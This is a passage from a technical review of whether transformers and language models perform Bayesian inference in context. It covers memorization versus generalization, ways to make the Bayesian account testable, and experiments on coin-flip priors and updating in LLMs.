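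Wurgaft and colleagues cite the work of Elmoznino and colleagues as support for a trade-off between loss and complexity in training. That work concerns the simplicity of the model that a network infers from one prompt, but the question here is why training would favour ridge regression over memorizing a list of tasks. The code length doesn't include the bits needed to describe the network. On a finite list of tasks, the memorizing predictor gives the shortest code on average, so this loss alone would favour it. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest penalizing the learner's own complexity as a future improvement. If training favours ridge regression because it is simpler, that preference must come from the architecture or from gradient descent.

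### A race between two circuits

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains the threshold without assuming a Bayesian learner. The training data use a fixed list of $M$ items, each with a random label of +1 or −1. A prompt shows $L$ labelled items and then repeats one of them without its label. The network can remember the label from training or copy it from the prompt. Their one-layer transformer memorized the labels when $M$ was well below 10,000 and copied them when $M$ was well above that.

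They simplified the network to two parts whose outputs add up. A feed-forward part sees only the final item and memorizes its label, while an attention part finds the matching item in the prompt and copies the label. Copying starts very slowly and then develops abruptly, after a time of about

$$t_{\text{copy}}\approx L\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-b_0},$$

where $b_0$ is the initial strength of the attention to matching items. Meanwhile, each label that the feed-forward part memorizes reduces the remaining loss and so weakens the training signal for copying. If memorization finishes first, copying never develops. The threshold is therefore the list length at which memorizing takes as long as learning to copy.

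This gave them a prediction they could test using separate networks. They measured how long feed-forward networks without attention took to memorize lists of different lengths, and found that the time grew as about $M^{0.7}$. Since $t_{\text{copy}}$ is proportional to the prompt length $L$, the threshold should grow as $L^{1/0.7}$, or $L^{1.43}$. In the full transformer, the measured exponent was 1.41. The theory doesn't give the threshold, which depends on an unknown constant. But the predicted exponent comes from a different experiment, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their parameters to the transformers whose behaviour they explain.

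The race also explains why identical training can have different results. Lowering $b_0$ by 0.7 doubles the time to learn copying and raises the threshold about 2.7 times. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks near the threshold, varying only the random seed. Most either learned to copy fairly early or never did. A formula based only on training steps and the number of tasks assigns the same intermediate weight to all of them, so it could be wrong about nearly every network even if it is right about the average.

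The feed-forward part could memorize lists of up to 50,000 items, so a limit on storage doesn't explain their threshold. In the simplified model, copying later fades only if training penalizes large weights in the attention part. Without that penalty, the network can keep both copying and memorization, because they give the same answer on training sequences. This may not hold in regression, where the memorizing predictor and ridge regression usually disagree.

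The result of Gibson and colleagues' experiment on Markov chains is better explained by a race between circuits than by code length. Slowing the growth of the generalizing circuit roughly doubled the threshold, but changed neither the loss of the two ideal predictors nor the length of the code that computes them. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could account for this result only with refitted parameters.

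### Predicting the switch from the data

Cagnetta and Christensen describe the earlier Bayesian framework as "phenomenological" and derive the switch to memorization without fitting parameters. They use the urn task in the form of documents, with $M$ topics, a vocabulary of $K$ words, and $N$ training documents of $T$ words each. Their Bayesian learner knows the number of topics and the distribution that generated them, but has to infer each topic's word probabilities. There are $M(K-1)$ unknown numbers, and the learner's average excess loss per word, compared with a predictor that knows the topics, is approximately

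$$\frac{M(K-1)}{2NT}.$$

With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, there are 15,872 unknown numbers, and the excess falls to 0.005 after about 12,400 documents. Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers with many combinations of these quantities. The losses on training topics lay close to a single curve when plotted against $NT/(MK)$, the number of training words per unknown, and they approached the memorizing predictor's loss at the predicted rate.

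We can estimate when the switch happens by setting this excess equal to $\Delta L$, the loss that memorizing saves. This gives $N\approx M(K-1)/(2T\,\Delta L)$, which has the same structure as Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for $N^*$, with the number of unknowns in place of file size and an exponent of 1. The estimate grows faster than linearly with the number of topics, because $\Delta L$ shrinks as topics are added. The trade-off between loss and complexity therefore still applies, with a measure of complexity that comes from the data.

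This Bayesian learner doesn't explain why a transformer generalizes. It is given the source prior from the start, so it would make the generalizing predictor's forecasts before seeing any training documents, whereas a transformer has to learn them. Cagnetta and Christensen explain generalization separately. The generalizing forecast is a linear function of the word counts in the prompt, so a network needs to learn about $K^2$ numbers to produce it, however many topics there are. With enough topics, that takes much less data than learning every topic, so generalization comes first.

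Other recent theories derive both stages without a Bayesian learner. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) follows the loss under gradient descent in a simplified model. When tasks have dimension 10, the error on new tasks rises during training with 10 training tasks but falls steadily with 100.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, study kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new prompt with the training prompts using a fixed measure of similarity. As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression fits polynomials of higher degree. They show that keeping only the low-degree terms of the memorizing predictor gives approximately ridge regression.

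The two-task list shows why. After one example with $x=1$, the memorizing predictor's estimate is the S-shaped curve $\tanh(4y)$. The straight line through the origin that best fits this curve on the training data has a slope of

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[wy]}{\mathbb{E}[y^2]}=\frac{1}{1+0.25}=0.8,$$

which is exactly the ridge estimate. The slope depends only on the mean and variance of the tasks, and the list of $+1$ and $-1$ has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian. In the full problem, the relevant terms are cubic, because a prediction multiplies the new input by an earlier input and its target. Terms of higher degree then bend the estimate towards the listed tasks.

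If transformers learn in a similar way, a network can match a Gaussian prior without having learned that its tasks are Gaussian, because it has not yet learned the features that distinguish its list of training tasks from a Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers by removing the higher-order statistics of the training tasks while keeping the number of tasks fixed, which substantially delayed memorization. They conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on their number. A modified list of the same length should compress to roughly the same size, so Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would predict a long delay only if the change also reduced how much memorizing lowers the loss.

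The result for Laplace tasks is harder to explain with low-degree terms. A learner that had learned only the mean and covariance of its tasks would use ridge regression for a Laplace source too, but Raventós and colleagues concluded that their networks learned the better Laplace predictor. Those networks must have learned some higher-order features of the source before they learned the individual tasks. This is possible with a long list of tasks, because the fourth moments of thousands of vectors are close to those of the distribution they came from. The theory would then predict that the fitted prior starts as a Gaussian and becomes a Laplace distribution during training, before any shift towards the list.

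## Which restrictions on the prior make the account testable?

Experiments can refute the Bayesian account if its defenders limit their choice of prior before the test, even though theories of training can't yet predict which prior an arbitrary network will have. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, make the same point about human vision. They describe the Bayesian approach as a mathematical language, too flexible to count as a specific falsifiable hypothesis, and observe that building a Bayesian model of existing data is not very difficult. To be useful, they argue, such models must also make quantitative predictions about new results. At least five kinds of restriction on the prior can make a model do this, ranging from fixing it completely to only penalizing flexible priors.

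### A prior fixed by how the data were made

The strictest restriction allows only the prior that generated the training sequences. The account then fails for a network if the network's forecasts differ from that prior's posterior predictive by more than a tolerance stated beforehand. It has already failed for some networks trained on a finite list of tasks, because their forecasts matched ridge regression and did not follow the prior over that list.

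Feder and Urbanke avoided lists by drawing new parameters for every training sequence, so their training data define a single prior. They call the corresponding posterior predictive "informed Bayes". It uses the family of sources and the prior over their parameters, but not the parameters of the sequence it is predicting. They worked out how this predictor would behave in several new situations and compared trained transformers with it.

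In the simplest comparison, one small transformer was trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with uniformly distributed biases. Both then predicted flips from coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. For an exact Bayesian predictor, identifying which of two known coins is in use adds about one bit to the total log loss, and estimating an unknown bias over 257 flips adds about 3.3 bits. On the test sequences, the total loss of the Bayesian predictor with the two-point prior was 2.290 bits lower than that of the one with the uniform prior, and the losses of the two transformers differed by 2.293 bits.

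The harder tests used Markov chains. In the "product source", each token is a label for a pair of symbols. Each symbol has eight possible values, so there are 64 labels. The two symbols follow independent chains, and the table that matches labels to pairs is the same in every training sequence. A predictor that exploits this structure has to learn only two 8 × 8 transition tables instead of one 64 × 64 table.

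Feder and Urbanke then tested a trained network on sequences with the 64 labels randomly permuted. If we read these labels with the old table, the two symbols no longer follow independent chains. A Bayesian with the training prior can't learn this however long the sequence is, because the prior gives such sources no weight. Its extra loss per token, compared with a predictor that knows the true transition probabilities, settles in the long run at

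$$\big[H(A_{t+1}\mid A_t)+H(B_{t+1}\mid B_t)\big]-H(A_{t+1},B_{t+1}\mid A_t,B_t),$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ are the two symbols at position $t$ and $H$ is conditional entropy. This is the information about the next pair that two separate chains cannot use. In one setting it comes to 2.237 bits. Sequences of 1,024 tokens are too short to reach the limit, and the exact Bayesian's extra loss on the test sequences was 2.299 bits. The transformer's was 2.309.

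Permuted sequences practically never occur in training, so the training loss did little to push the network toward Bayesian predictions on them. The transformer still did almost exactly as badly on them as its prior implies. Networks trained on part of a sphere, by contrast, did better outside their training range than any prior confined to that range allows.

The long-run loss tests only part of the prior, though. Any predictor that uses transition frequencies to estimate the two chains separately would approach the same limit, whatever its prior over the transition probabilities. That prior matters more early in a sequence, where the networks matched the exact Bayesian less closely. After 32 permuted tokens, the two-layer network's loss was 0.209 bits above the exact Bayesian's, and the four-layer network's was 0.062 bits above.

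In another test, one or both chains switched to new transition probabilities after 256 tokens. Informed Bayes gives no weight to such a switch and keeps combining old and new transitions. Its losses on the two chains add up, so two changes should raise its loss twice as much as one. At the end of the sequence, two changes raised the transformer's loss by 0.350 bits, compared with 0.345 bits for twice the effect of one change. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two chains separately and alike would show this doubling. The transformer's loss also closely followed the Bayesian curve through the jump after the switch and the decline that followed, which is stronger evidence that it behaves like informed Bayes.

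The last comparison tested copying. In the "shared-base source", each row of a 64-state transition table is a random distortion of one unknown base distribution. If the rows differ enough, then when a token recurs, the token that followed it earlier helps predict the next one. To measure how much it helps, the experimenters trained one transformer on ordered sequences and another on shuffled ones, which can teach a network frequencies but not copying. They compared the difference in loss with the difference between two Bayesian predictors, one of which ignored order. When every row equalled the base distribution, using order slightly increased the loss for both the transformer and the Bayesian predictor. With more uneven rows, it reduced the loss after 64 tokens by 0.263 bits for the transformer and 0.262 bits for the Bayesian predictor, with standard errors just under 0.03.

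| Quantity, in bits | Predicted | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the two-point coin prior, over 256 predictions | 2.290 | 2.293 |
| Extra loss per token with permuted labels | 2.237 in the long run, 2.299 at 1,024 tokens | 2.309 at 1,024 tokens |
| Extra loss per token after both chains change | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Saving per token from the order of the tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

Some of their networks failed under the strict restriction. In a version of the product source with 16 labels, each sequence matched labels to pairs with a new random table, which a predictor had to infer from the sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 0.038 bits for informed Bayes but 0.143 and 0.134 for two networks with two layers. The networks' losses are close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that treats the labels as an ordinary 16-state chain. If defenders could choose the prior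 afterwards, they could call these networks roughly Bayesian with that cruder prior. Networks with eight layers and four times as much training reached 0.040 bits.

Feder and Urbanke limit their claims to synthetic sources with at most 64 symbols and networks of at most 26 million parameters. They expect the correspondence to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family. They also warn that matching losses don't show that a network computes a posterior. On sequences from the training distribution, equal expected losses imply equal forecasts, because the difference in loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. But with permuted labels or changed chains, two predictors can have the same average loss and quite different forecasts.

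### Choosing between classes of function

A prior fixed by the data can also cover several classes of task. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested whether transformers infer the class as an exact Bayesian would. They built on *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), which introduced test problems with a computable posterior and too many tasks to memorize.

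Each prompt in their first experiment lists inputs and outputs of a function on 16 symbols. Half the functions are rotations, which add a fixed number to the input and wrap around at 16. The other half are arbitrary one-to-one mappings. There are only 16 rotations but about $2\times10^{13}$ mappings, so a few pairs that fit a rotation are strong evidence for one. After $k$ such pairs, the odds in favour of a rotation are

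$$\frac{15!}{(16-k)!},$$

which is 1 after one pair, 15 after two and 210 after three. The posterior probability of a rotation therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.938 and then 0.995.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came fairly close to this posterior when the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15. The entropy of its forecasts differed from the Bayesian value by 0.12 bits on average. For a network with 25 million parameters, the difference was 0.008 bits. After a pair that contradicted the rotation, the small network's forecasts stopped following the rotation in a single step, as Bayes' rule requires.

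In another test, the symbols had new meanings in every sequence, which were stated at the start of the prompt. The prompt still contained everything needed to identify a rotation, so the Bayesian forecasts were equivalent, but the small network's average error was 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. When arbitrary labels kept the same meaning in every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits.

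Dalal and colleagues traced the failure to combining two steps. One network learned to translate the changing labels into numbers with perfect accuracy. Another, which had to translate a label, add a given number and translate back, was right only 18.6% of the time. With changing labels, the networks still predicted involutions, functions that return every symbol to itself when applied twice, with an error of only 0.009 bits. To recognise an involution, a network only has to check whether an earlier output leads back to its input. The networks failed on maps of the form $ax+b$ on 17 numbers even with fixed labels, with an error of about 1.1 bits at both 2.8 million and 25 million parameters. However, Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training or the gradual introduction of harder data that they had used with rotations.

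A looser version of the account could accommodate the failure on rotations. A Bayesian that gave rotations no weight would have an average error of about 1.3 bits on an equal mix of the two kinds of sequence, close to the error of the small network. That network also learned to rule out outputs that had already appeared, as such a Bayesian would. A defender could therefore call the network Bayesian with a prior over arbitrary mappings only, even though half its training functions were rotations, but the strict restriction excludes this answer.

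### One prior for prompts of every length

If a defender may choose any prior but must use the same one for every prompt, the account fails when the answers at different prompt lengths require different priors.

Regression prompts in which every input is $x=1$ provide a simple test. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior, as shown earlier, the Bayesian answer after $n$ such examples is $c_n\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average target, $c_n=nR/(nR+1)$ and $R$ is the ratio of prior variance to noise variance. The answer therefore reveals the ratio:

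$$R=\frac{c_n}{n(1-c_n)}.$$

If a network answers $0.8y$ after one example, its ratio is 4, so it must answer $\tfrac{16}{17}\bar y$, or $0.941\bar y$, after four examples. If it still answers $0.8\bar y$ after four, those prompts imply a ratio of 1, and no single Gaussian prior fits both answers.

The experimenter has to vary the targets as well as the prompt length. If the average target is always 1, the earlier two-point prior on $+0.803$ and $-0.803$ explains both answers, because with a noise variance of 0.25 it gives 0.80 after both one example and four. A single target of 2 is enough to rule out that prior. If the network answers $0.8y$ for every $y$, Tweedie's formula leaves only the Gaussian prior, and the contradiction then rules out priors of every shape.

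Changing the likelihood would still save the account. If the network treated the noise as one error shared by all the examples in a prompt, four examples would be no more informative than one, and $0.8\bar y$ would be the right answer to both prompts. But that is a different hypothesis, and it contradicts how the experimenter generated the data.

Such contradictions are harder to detect with long prompts. With a ratio of 4, $c_{16}$ is 0.985, and an error of 0.01 in either direction changes the implied ratio to 2.4 or 11.5. The same error in $c_4$ changes it only to about 3.4 or 4.9. A network's approximation may also be worst at intermediate lengths. Feder and Urbanke found that their eight-layer networks on the source with hidden tables were 0.022 to 0.025 bits above informed Bayes after 256 tokens but only about 0.002 after 1,024. They suggest that the middle of a sequence is hardest because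 the posterior there is neither spread out nor settled. Testing only very short and very long prompts would miss most of this error.

For coin flips, the martingale and order-invariance tests already check this restriction without requiring a specified prior. When a network outputs only a single number, comparing its outputs at different prompt lengths is a practical substitute for the martingale test.

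Some regression networks seem to follow a single prior at all lengths. Wakayama and Suzuki trained a transformer on 12.8 million prompts of up to 15 examples and recovered the regression coefficients that its answers implied. These closely matched the Bayesian coefficients for the mixture of tasks used in training, and the Bayes Gap was below 0.01 on 1,000 test prompts. Other networks may not follow a single prior. Wurgaft and colleagues describe networks partway through training as a fixed blend of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, and such a blend would break the restriction on prompts from new tasks.

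### Answers to a different kind of question

A prior describes the tasks, so it should stay the same when the question changes. We can fit a prior to a network's answers to one kind of question and use it, without refitting, to predict answers to another. The account fails if the predictions are wrong, or if the two kinds of question lead to incompatible priors. Maloney and Zhang call the second check a comparison test, and consider a failure serious grounds for doubting that human perception is Bayesian.

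*Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) proposes transfer tests because near-ideal performance is only weak evidence of Bayesian inference. A learner could perform well by storing a separate response rule for every situation it has practised. When a new situation combines a familiar prior with an unfamiliar noise level, a Bayesian can adjust immediately, but a learner with stored rules needs more practice.

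Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues ran this test on people in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (2020). Participants guessed the position of a hidden octopus from eight scattered dots, and feedback taught them where octopuses of each colour tended to be. After three blocks of trials, the experimenters introduced clouds of dots with a much wider scatter. A Bayesian would immediately rely less on these dots and more on the prior, but participants in the first experiment did not do so to any significant degree. In a second experiment, participants who had been told that the two priors differed in width did adjust, but still relied on the dots far more than an ideal Bayesian would.

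In *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013) had more success carrying a prior over from one question to another. They asked ten people which of two faces was more familiar, and which of three was the odd one out. From each person's answers to each question, they inferred a prior over facial features. The two priors for one person were more alike than the priors for different people. The prior fitted to the familiarity answers also predicted the odd-one-out answers as accurately as the prior fitted to the odd-one-out answers.

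A similar test for transformers could use regression tasks with two prior variances, 1 and 4, and two noise variances, 0.25 and 1, with markers in the prompt indicating both. Training would omit the combination of prior variance 4 and noise variance 1. After one example with $x=1$, the Bayesian answers are $0.8y$, $0.5y$ and $0.941y$ for the three trained combinations, and $\tfrac{4}{4+1}y$, or $0.8y$, for the omitted one. A network with separate estimates of the prior and the noise could produce this last answer without further training, whereas three separately learned rules would not determine it.

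If the network failed on the missing combination, that would be evidence against the claim that it has a prior it can reuse. Its forecasts could still match Bayes' rule on the kinds of prompt it trained on, and low training loss gives us reason to expect only this weaker result. Hill and colleagues' regression networks failed in roughly this way on inputs from unfamiliar directions.

### A predicted response to new training tasks

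A defender of the account might concede that a network's prior differs from the source prior for unknown reasons, but still predict how the network's prior will change when the training tasks change. The account then fails if retraining on different tasks does not change the prior, or changes it in a way the defender did not predict.

In the earlier example, a network answers $0.9y$ where ridge regression answers $0.8y$. A defender may explain this by saying that the network underestimates the noise variance as 1/9. If the experimenter then trains a new network on tasks with variance 4 instead of 1, this explanation predicts a task-to-noise variance ratio of 36 and an answer of $0.973y$. An answer of $0.9y$ would refute the explanation and suggest that the ratio came from the architecture.

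Several experiments changed the tasks in this way, and the networks mostly responded as a Bayesian would. When *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* doubled the relative frequency of +3, the network's starting estimate moved from 0 to 1, the new prior mean. The Laplace control of Raventós and colleagues also supports the account, but less clearly, because its reference predictor was itself a network.

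Feder and Urbanke provide a more discriminating case. When a token appears for the first time in a Markov chain, nothing in the sequence shows directly what tends to follow it. In the shared-base source, the rest of the sequence still helps because all the rows of the transition matrix derive from the same base distribution. In a control source, that base is always uniform, so the other rows give no information about which token is likely to come next. After 64 tokens in one setting, a transformer trained on the shared-base source saved 0.793 bits compared with a uniform guess, close to the Bayesian saving of 0.799. A transformer trained on the control source saved less than 0.0005 bits, where the Bayesian saving is zero.

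A simpler rule, forecasting from overall token frequencies, also does well on the shared-base source when the rows are fairly similar. When the rows were very uneven, this rule lost 0.211 bits more than the Bayesian predictor, while the transformer lost 0.012 bits more. In a similar check in the copying experiment, the network trained on shuffled sequences came within 0.0043 bits of the Bayesian predictor that ignores order, at every prompt length up to 16 tokens.

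These successes are less surprising than they look. Each network was trained to minimise its loss on the new tasks, and the Bayesian forecast minimises that loss, so the successes show that the training worked. The restriction is more demanding where low training loss doesn't determine the network's behaviour, as on prompts far from the training data. For the networks trained on part of a sphere, for example, a defender of the account could predict how far the fitted prior would extend if the training region were widened. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula comes close to such a prediction for longer task lists, but only after someone has fitted its three parameters to trained networks.

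The prior should not depend on details that don't affect the tasks. A prior fitted to the networks in the rotation experiments fails this requirement. Dalal and colleagues show that relabelling the symbols doesn't affect an exact Bayesian's posterior over classes, provided the prompt reveals the new labels. Yet networks learned to favour rotations when trained with fixed labels but not with changing ones. If we describe both kinds of network as Bayesian with respect to a fitted prior, that prior must depend on how the experimenters labelled the symbols.

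### A penalty for flexible priors

The loosest restriction allows any prior, even one fitted afterwards, but requires comparing it with non-Bayesian explanations using a score that accounts for its flexibility. The Bayesian account loses if one of those explanations scores better.

One suitable score is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the data when we average over its adjustable parameters instead of choosing the best values. Suppose a coin gives six heads in ten flips. A model that fixes the bias at 0.5 gives the exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024. A model with an adjustable bias gives it a higher probability, about 1/840, at a bias of 0.6. But averaged uniformly over all biases, the probability is only 1/2,310, because most biases fit badly. The fixed model's score is therefore about 2.3 times higher. If nine of the ten flips were heads, the adjustable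 model's score would be about 9 times higher. The negative base-2 logarithm of the marginal likelihood is a description length, the number of bits needed to encode the data with the model, so a higher score means a shorter description.

To apply this to a transformer, we treat its measured answers as the data. Each explanation must assign those answers a probability, allowing for measurement error. For a smooth model with $k$ adjustable numbers and $N$ measurements, the penalty for flexibility is roughly $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 N$ bits, the same formula that Feder and Urbanke use for the extra bits needed to learn a source. With 1,000 measurements, the penalty would be about 40 bits for a prior with eight adjustable weights and about 5 for a rival rule with one adjustable number. The fitted prior would therefore have to describe the answers at least 35 bits better than the rival to be preferred.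 The blurred list of Raventós and colleagues had only one adjustable number, its width, and even at its best width it performed worse than the networks.

Houlsby and colleagues made comparisons of this kind for their fitted priors over faces, using accuracy on new answers instead of description length. When they replaced each detailed prior with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, predictions became significantly worse on both the familiarity and odd-one-out questions, so the detail was more than noise in the fit. They also compared their method with a Gaussian-process classifier, a flexible algorithm that learns to map faces to answers without a prior over faces. The Bayesian model predicted familiarity answers significantly better, but its advantage on the odd-one-out question was not significant ($p=0.076$). The classifier could not transfer what it learned from one question to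 the other.

For transformers, the rivals should include rules that could plausibly produce the same behaviour, such as least squares, a fixed blend of two predictors, or kernel regression with only low-degree terms. The result depends on which rivals the experimenter includes and how they spread probability over the possible priors before fitting. Losing such a comparison is weaker evidence against the Bayesian account than a contradiction would be, because a better-specified prior might win the next one.

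Even so, the penalty excludes the construction that makes every network Bayesian by treating each complete sequence as a latent task. For sequences of ten coin flips, that prior has 1,023 adjustable numbers, one for each forecast it has to explain. Fitting it amounts to listing the forecasts, so any rule that captures a real regularity in them with fewer numbers would get a better score.

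## What can be said of language models, whose training distribution nobody can write down?

In the coin and regression experiments, the researchers made the training data, so they knew the latent tasks and the rule that generated each sequence. A language model trains on trillions of words, and nobody has a list of the latent tasks behind them or an agreed way to divide the text into tasks. Xie and colleagues generated a synthetic training set partly because real pretraining data is messy. Feder and Urbanke could calculate how good a coin prior was before they tested a network, but such a calculation is rarely possible for language models.

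The strictest of the five restrictions, which allows only the prior that generated the data, therefore usually cannot be applied. Researchers instead infer the prior from the model's behaviour. They must also assume a likelihood, since a model may not treat a list of coin flips as independent. When the model's forecasts differ from a Bayesian reference, the cause could be an unusual prior or faulty updating.

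### A prior measured before any flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute language models' departures from Bayesian predictions to their priors. They tested open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 12 billion parameters. To measure each model's prior, they gave it 50 unfinished sentences, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities it assigned to heads and tails. Every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias.

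When the prompts included flips, the forecasts moved towards the coin's true bias. Three flips helped considerably, but a gap remained after 100. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most errors come from poor priors.

But a forecast made before any flips reveals only the mean of the prior. A prior with a mean of 0.7 could carry as much weight as one imagined flip, ten or a hundred. After three tails, those priors give heads a probability of 0.18, 0.54 and 0.68, so that forecast doesn't determine how quickly a correct updater should change its forecast as flips come in.

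The preference for heads may reflect a preference for common words rather than a belief about coins. Some of the models store "heads" as a single unit of text but need two units for "tails", which suggests that "heads" is the more common word. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) locates a preference for common words in the layer that converts a model's internal state into word probabilities. If this preference added a fixed amount to the log-odds of heads, more flips would not remove it. A model that started at 0.7 for this reason would still forecast 0.7 after 50 heads in 100 flips, whereas one that started at 0.7 because of a prior worth ten flips would forecast 0.52.

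To study updating, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They modelled the forecasts with two running counts, $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails, which start at the values set by the prior. At each flip,

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+\mathbf 1[\text{head}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+\mathbf 1[\text{tail}],\qquad \text{forecast}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

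With $\gamma=1$, this is Bayes' rule for a coin with a fixed bias. A smaller $\gamma$ discounts older flips. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for Mistral-7B, both instruction-tuned. In a long sequence, the latest flip has a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the total weight, which is 69% for Gemma and 9% for Mistral. Under Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, the latest of 100 flips has about 1%.

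These values don't support the conclusion that priors cause most of the errors. The filter discounts the prior along with the flips, so with Llama-3.1-8B's discount factor of 0.88, the prior keeps only 8% of its original weight after 20 flips. Under the paper's fitted model, later errors must therefore come mostly from the discount.

The discount could reflect a prior, though. A Bayesian who expects coins to change from time to time gives old flips less weight, and the coin did change in these sequences. A long sequence from an unchanged coin would help separate the two explanations, because a Bayesian unsure how often coins change would gradually discount old flips less, while a model with a fixed discount would not. Gupta and colleagues don't state the prior their filter started from, and they didn't use the priors measured without flips to predict the later forecasts.

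### Counting every flip at half weight

A faulty update rule can be impossible to distinguish from a different prior. Suppose a model has a uniform prior over the coin's bias but counts each flip as half a flip. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, its forecast is

$$\frac{1+h/2}{2+n/2}=\frac{h+2}{n+4}.$$

Suppose an updater starts from a uniform prior, which is worth one imagined head and one imagined tail, and gives each coin flip half its proper weight. It makes the same forecasts as a correct updater whose prior is worth two imagined heads and two imagined tails. The two agree at every prompt length, so we can't tell them apart from their next-flip forecasts. For any beta prior, halving the weight of the evidence has the same effect on these forecasts as doubling the strength of the prior. The same trade-off came up earlier for regression with unknown noise.

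The two models would differ if they also output their uncertainty about the bias itself. After five heads and five tails, the posterior standard deviation is 0.18 for the half-weight model and 0.13 for the correct updater. But to tell the models apart this way, an experimenter would have to assume that the forecasts are computed from the uncertainty the models output.

With other priors, the resemblance holds only at some prompt lengths. Suppose the half-weight model's prior gives equal weight to two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.8 instead of quadrupling them, as correct updating would. At first, the model's forecasts match those of a correct updater whose prior gives a fair coin a weight of 4/9 and splits the rest equally between the other two coins.

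| Prompt | Half-weight updating, two coins | Correct updating, three coins |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One head | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Two heads | 0.680 | 0.667 |
| Three heads | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| Seven heads, three tails | 0.765 | 0.654 |

No other prior over biases would fit all the half-weight forecasts either, because these forecasts fail the martingale test that Falck and colleagues applied to language models. After one head, the model forecasts 0.600, but if the next flip is drawn from that forecast, its average forecast afterwards is 0.608.

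Comparing two fixed hypotheses makes it easier to detect underweighting of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence changes the log-odds between them by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, whatever the prior was. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares models' updates with those the rule predicts. Every model updated too little, although larger models were more consistent with the rule. A strong prior can't explain the shortfall, but an inaccurate likelihood could. The paper leaves the cause open but links the shortfall to evidence statements to which the models assigned much lower probability than to the hypotheses.

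Some models overweight evidence. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed 100 coin flips to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Compared with those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior, the smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' forecasts frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. Only an extreme prior could explain a large overshoot. If a model forecast 0.95 after 75 heads in 100 flips, its prior would have to favour biases near 0.95 over biases near 0.75 by billions to one. The smaller models' forecasts also depended on whether the flips came in one prompt or over several turns of a conversation, so a fitted prior would have to change with the format.

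A model's beliefs can also show whether it is keeping to a prior or abandoning it too quickly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) examines models that chose experiments and gained little from background information in the prompt. It uses the movement test described earlier and a related martingale measure to rule out the explanation that the models kept to their priors. Their beliefs moved most at the first step, when data arrived.

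### Feeding a model's answers back to it

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method that psychologists use to infer people's priors. In their coin experiment, they told GPT-4 how many heads had come up in ten flips and asked how many to expect in another hundred. They converted the answer into a bias, simulated ten flips with that bias, and asked again. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each.

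To see why the chain can reveal a prior, suppose we draw a bias from the prior and flip a coin with that bias. Among all the cases that produce the same flips, the biases follow the posterior. If the model replaces the bias with a new draw from its posterior, the joint distribution of biases and flips therefore stays the same, as it does when we simulate new flips from the new bias. Once the biases follow the prior, they continue to do so, and under mild conditions the chain converges to the prior from any starting point. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

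GPT-4's answers ended up mostly near 0 and 1, similar to results from human participants. Taken literally, this is a prior under which most coins land on one side almost every time.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, propose another explanation. Suppose the model repeats the observed share instead of sampling from a posterior, answering 30 in 100 after three heads in ten. The simulated share $\theta$ then wanders at random until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. Its average doesn't change from round to round, so 30% of chains that start at three heads end at all heads and 70% at all tails. The final distribution depends on the starting value and contains no information about a prior. Much of this drift happens within twelve rounds, because the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ shrinks by a tenth each round and is down to 28% of its starting value after twelve.

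Cui and Yu tested six models from various starting values. GPT-4o-mini behaved much like the rule that repeats the observed share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B each settled on one distribution regardless of the starting value, and none of these distributions was concentrated at the two extremes. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so their explanation of its result is plausible but unconfirmed.

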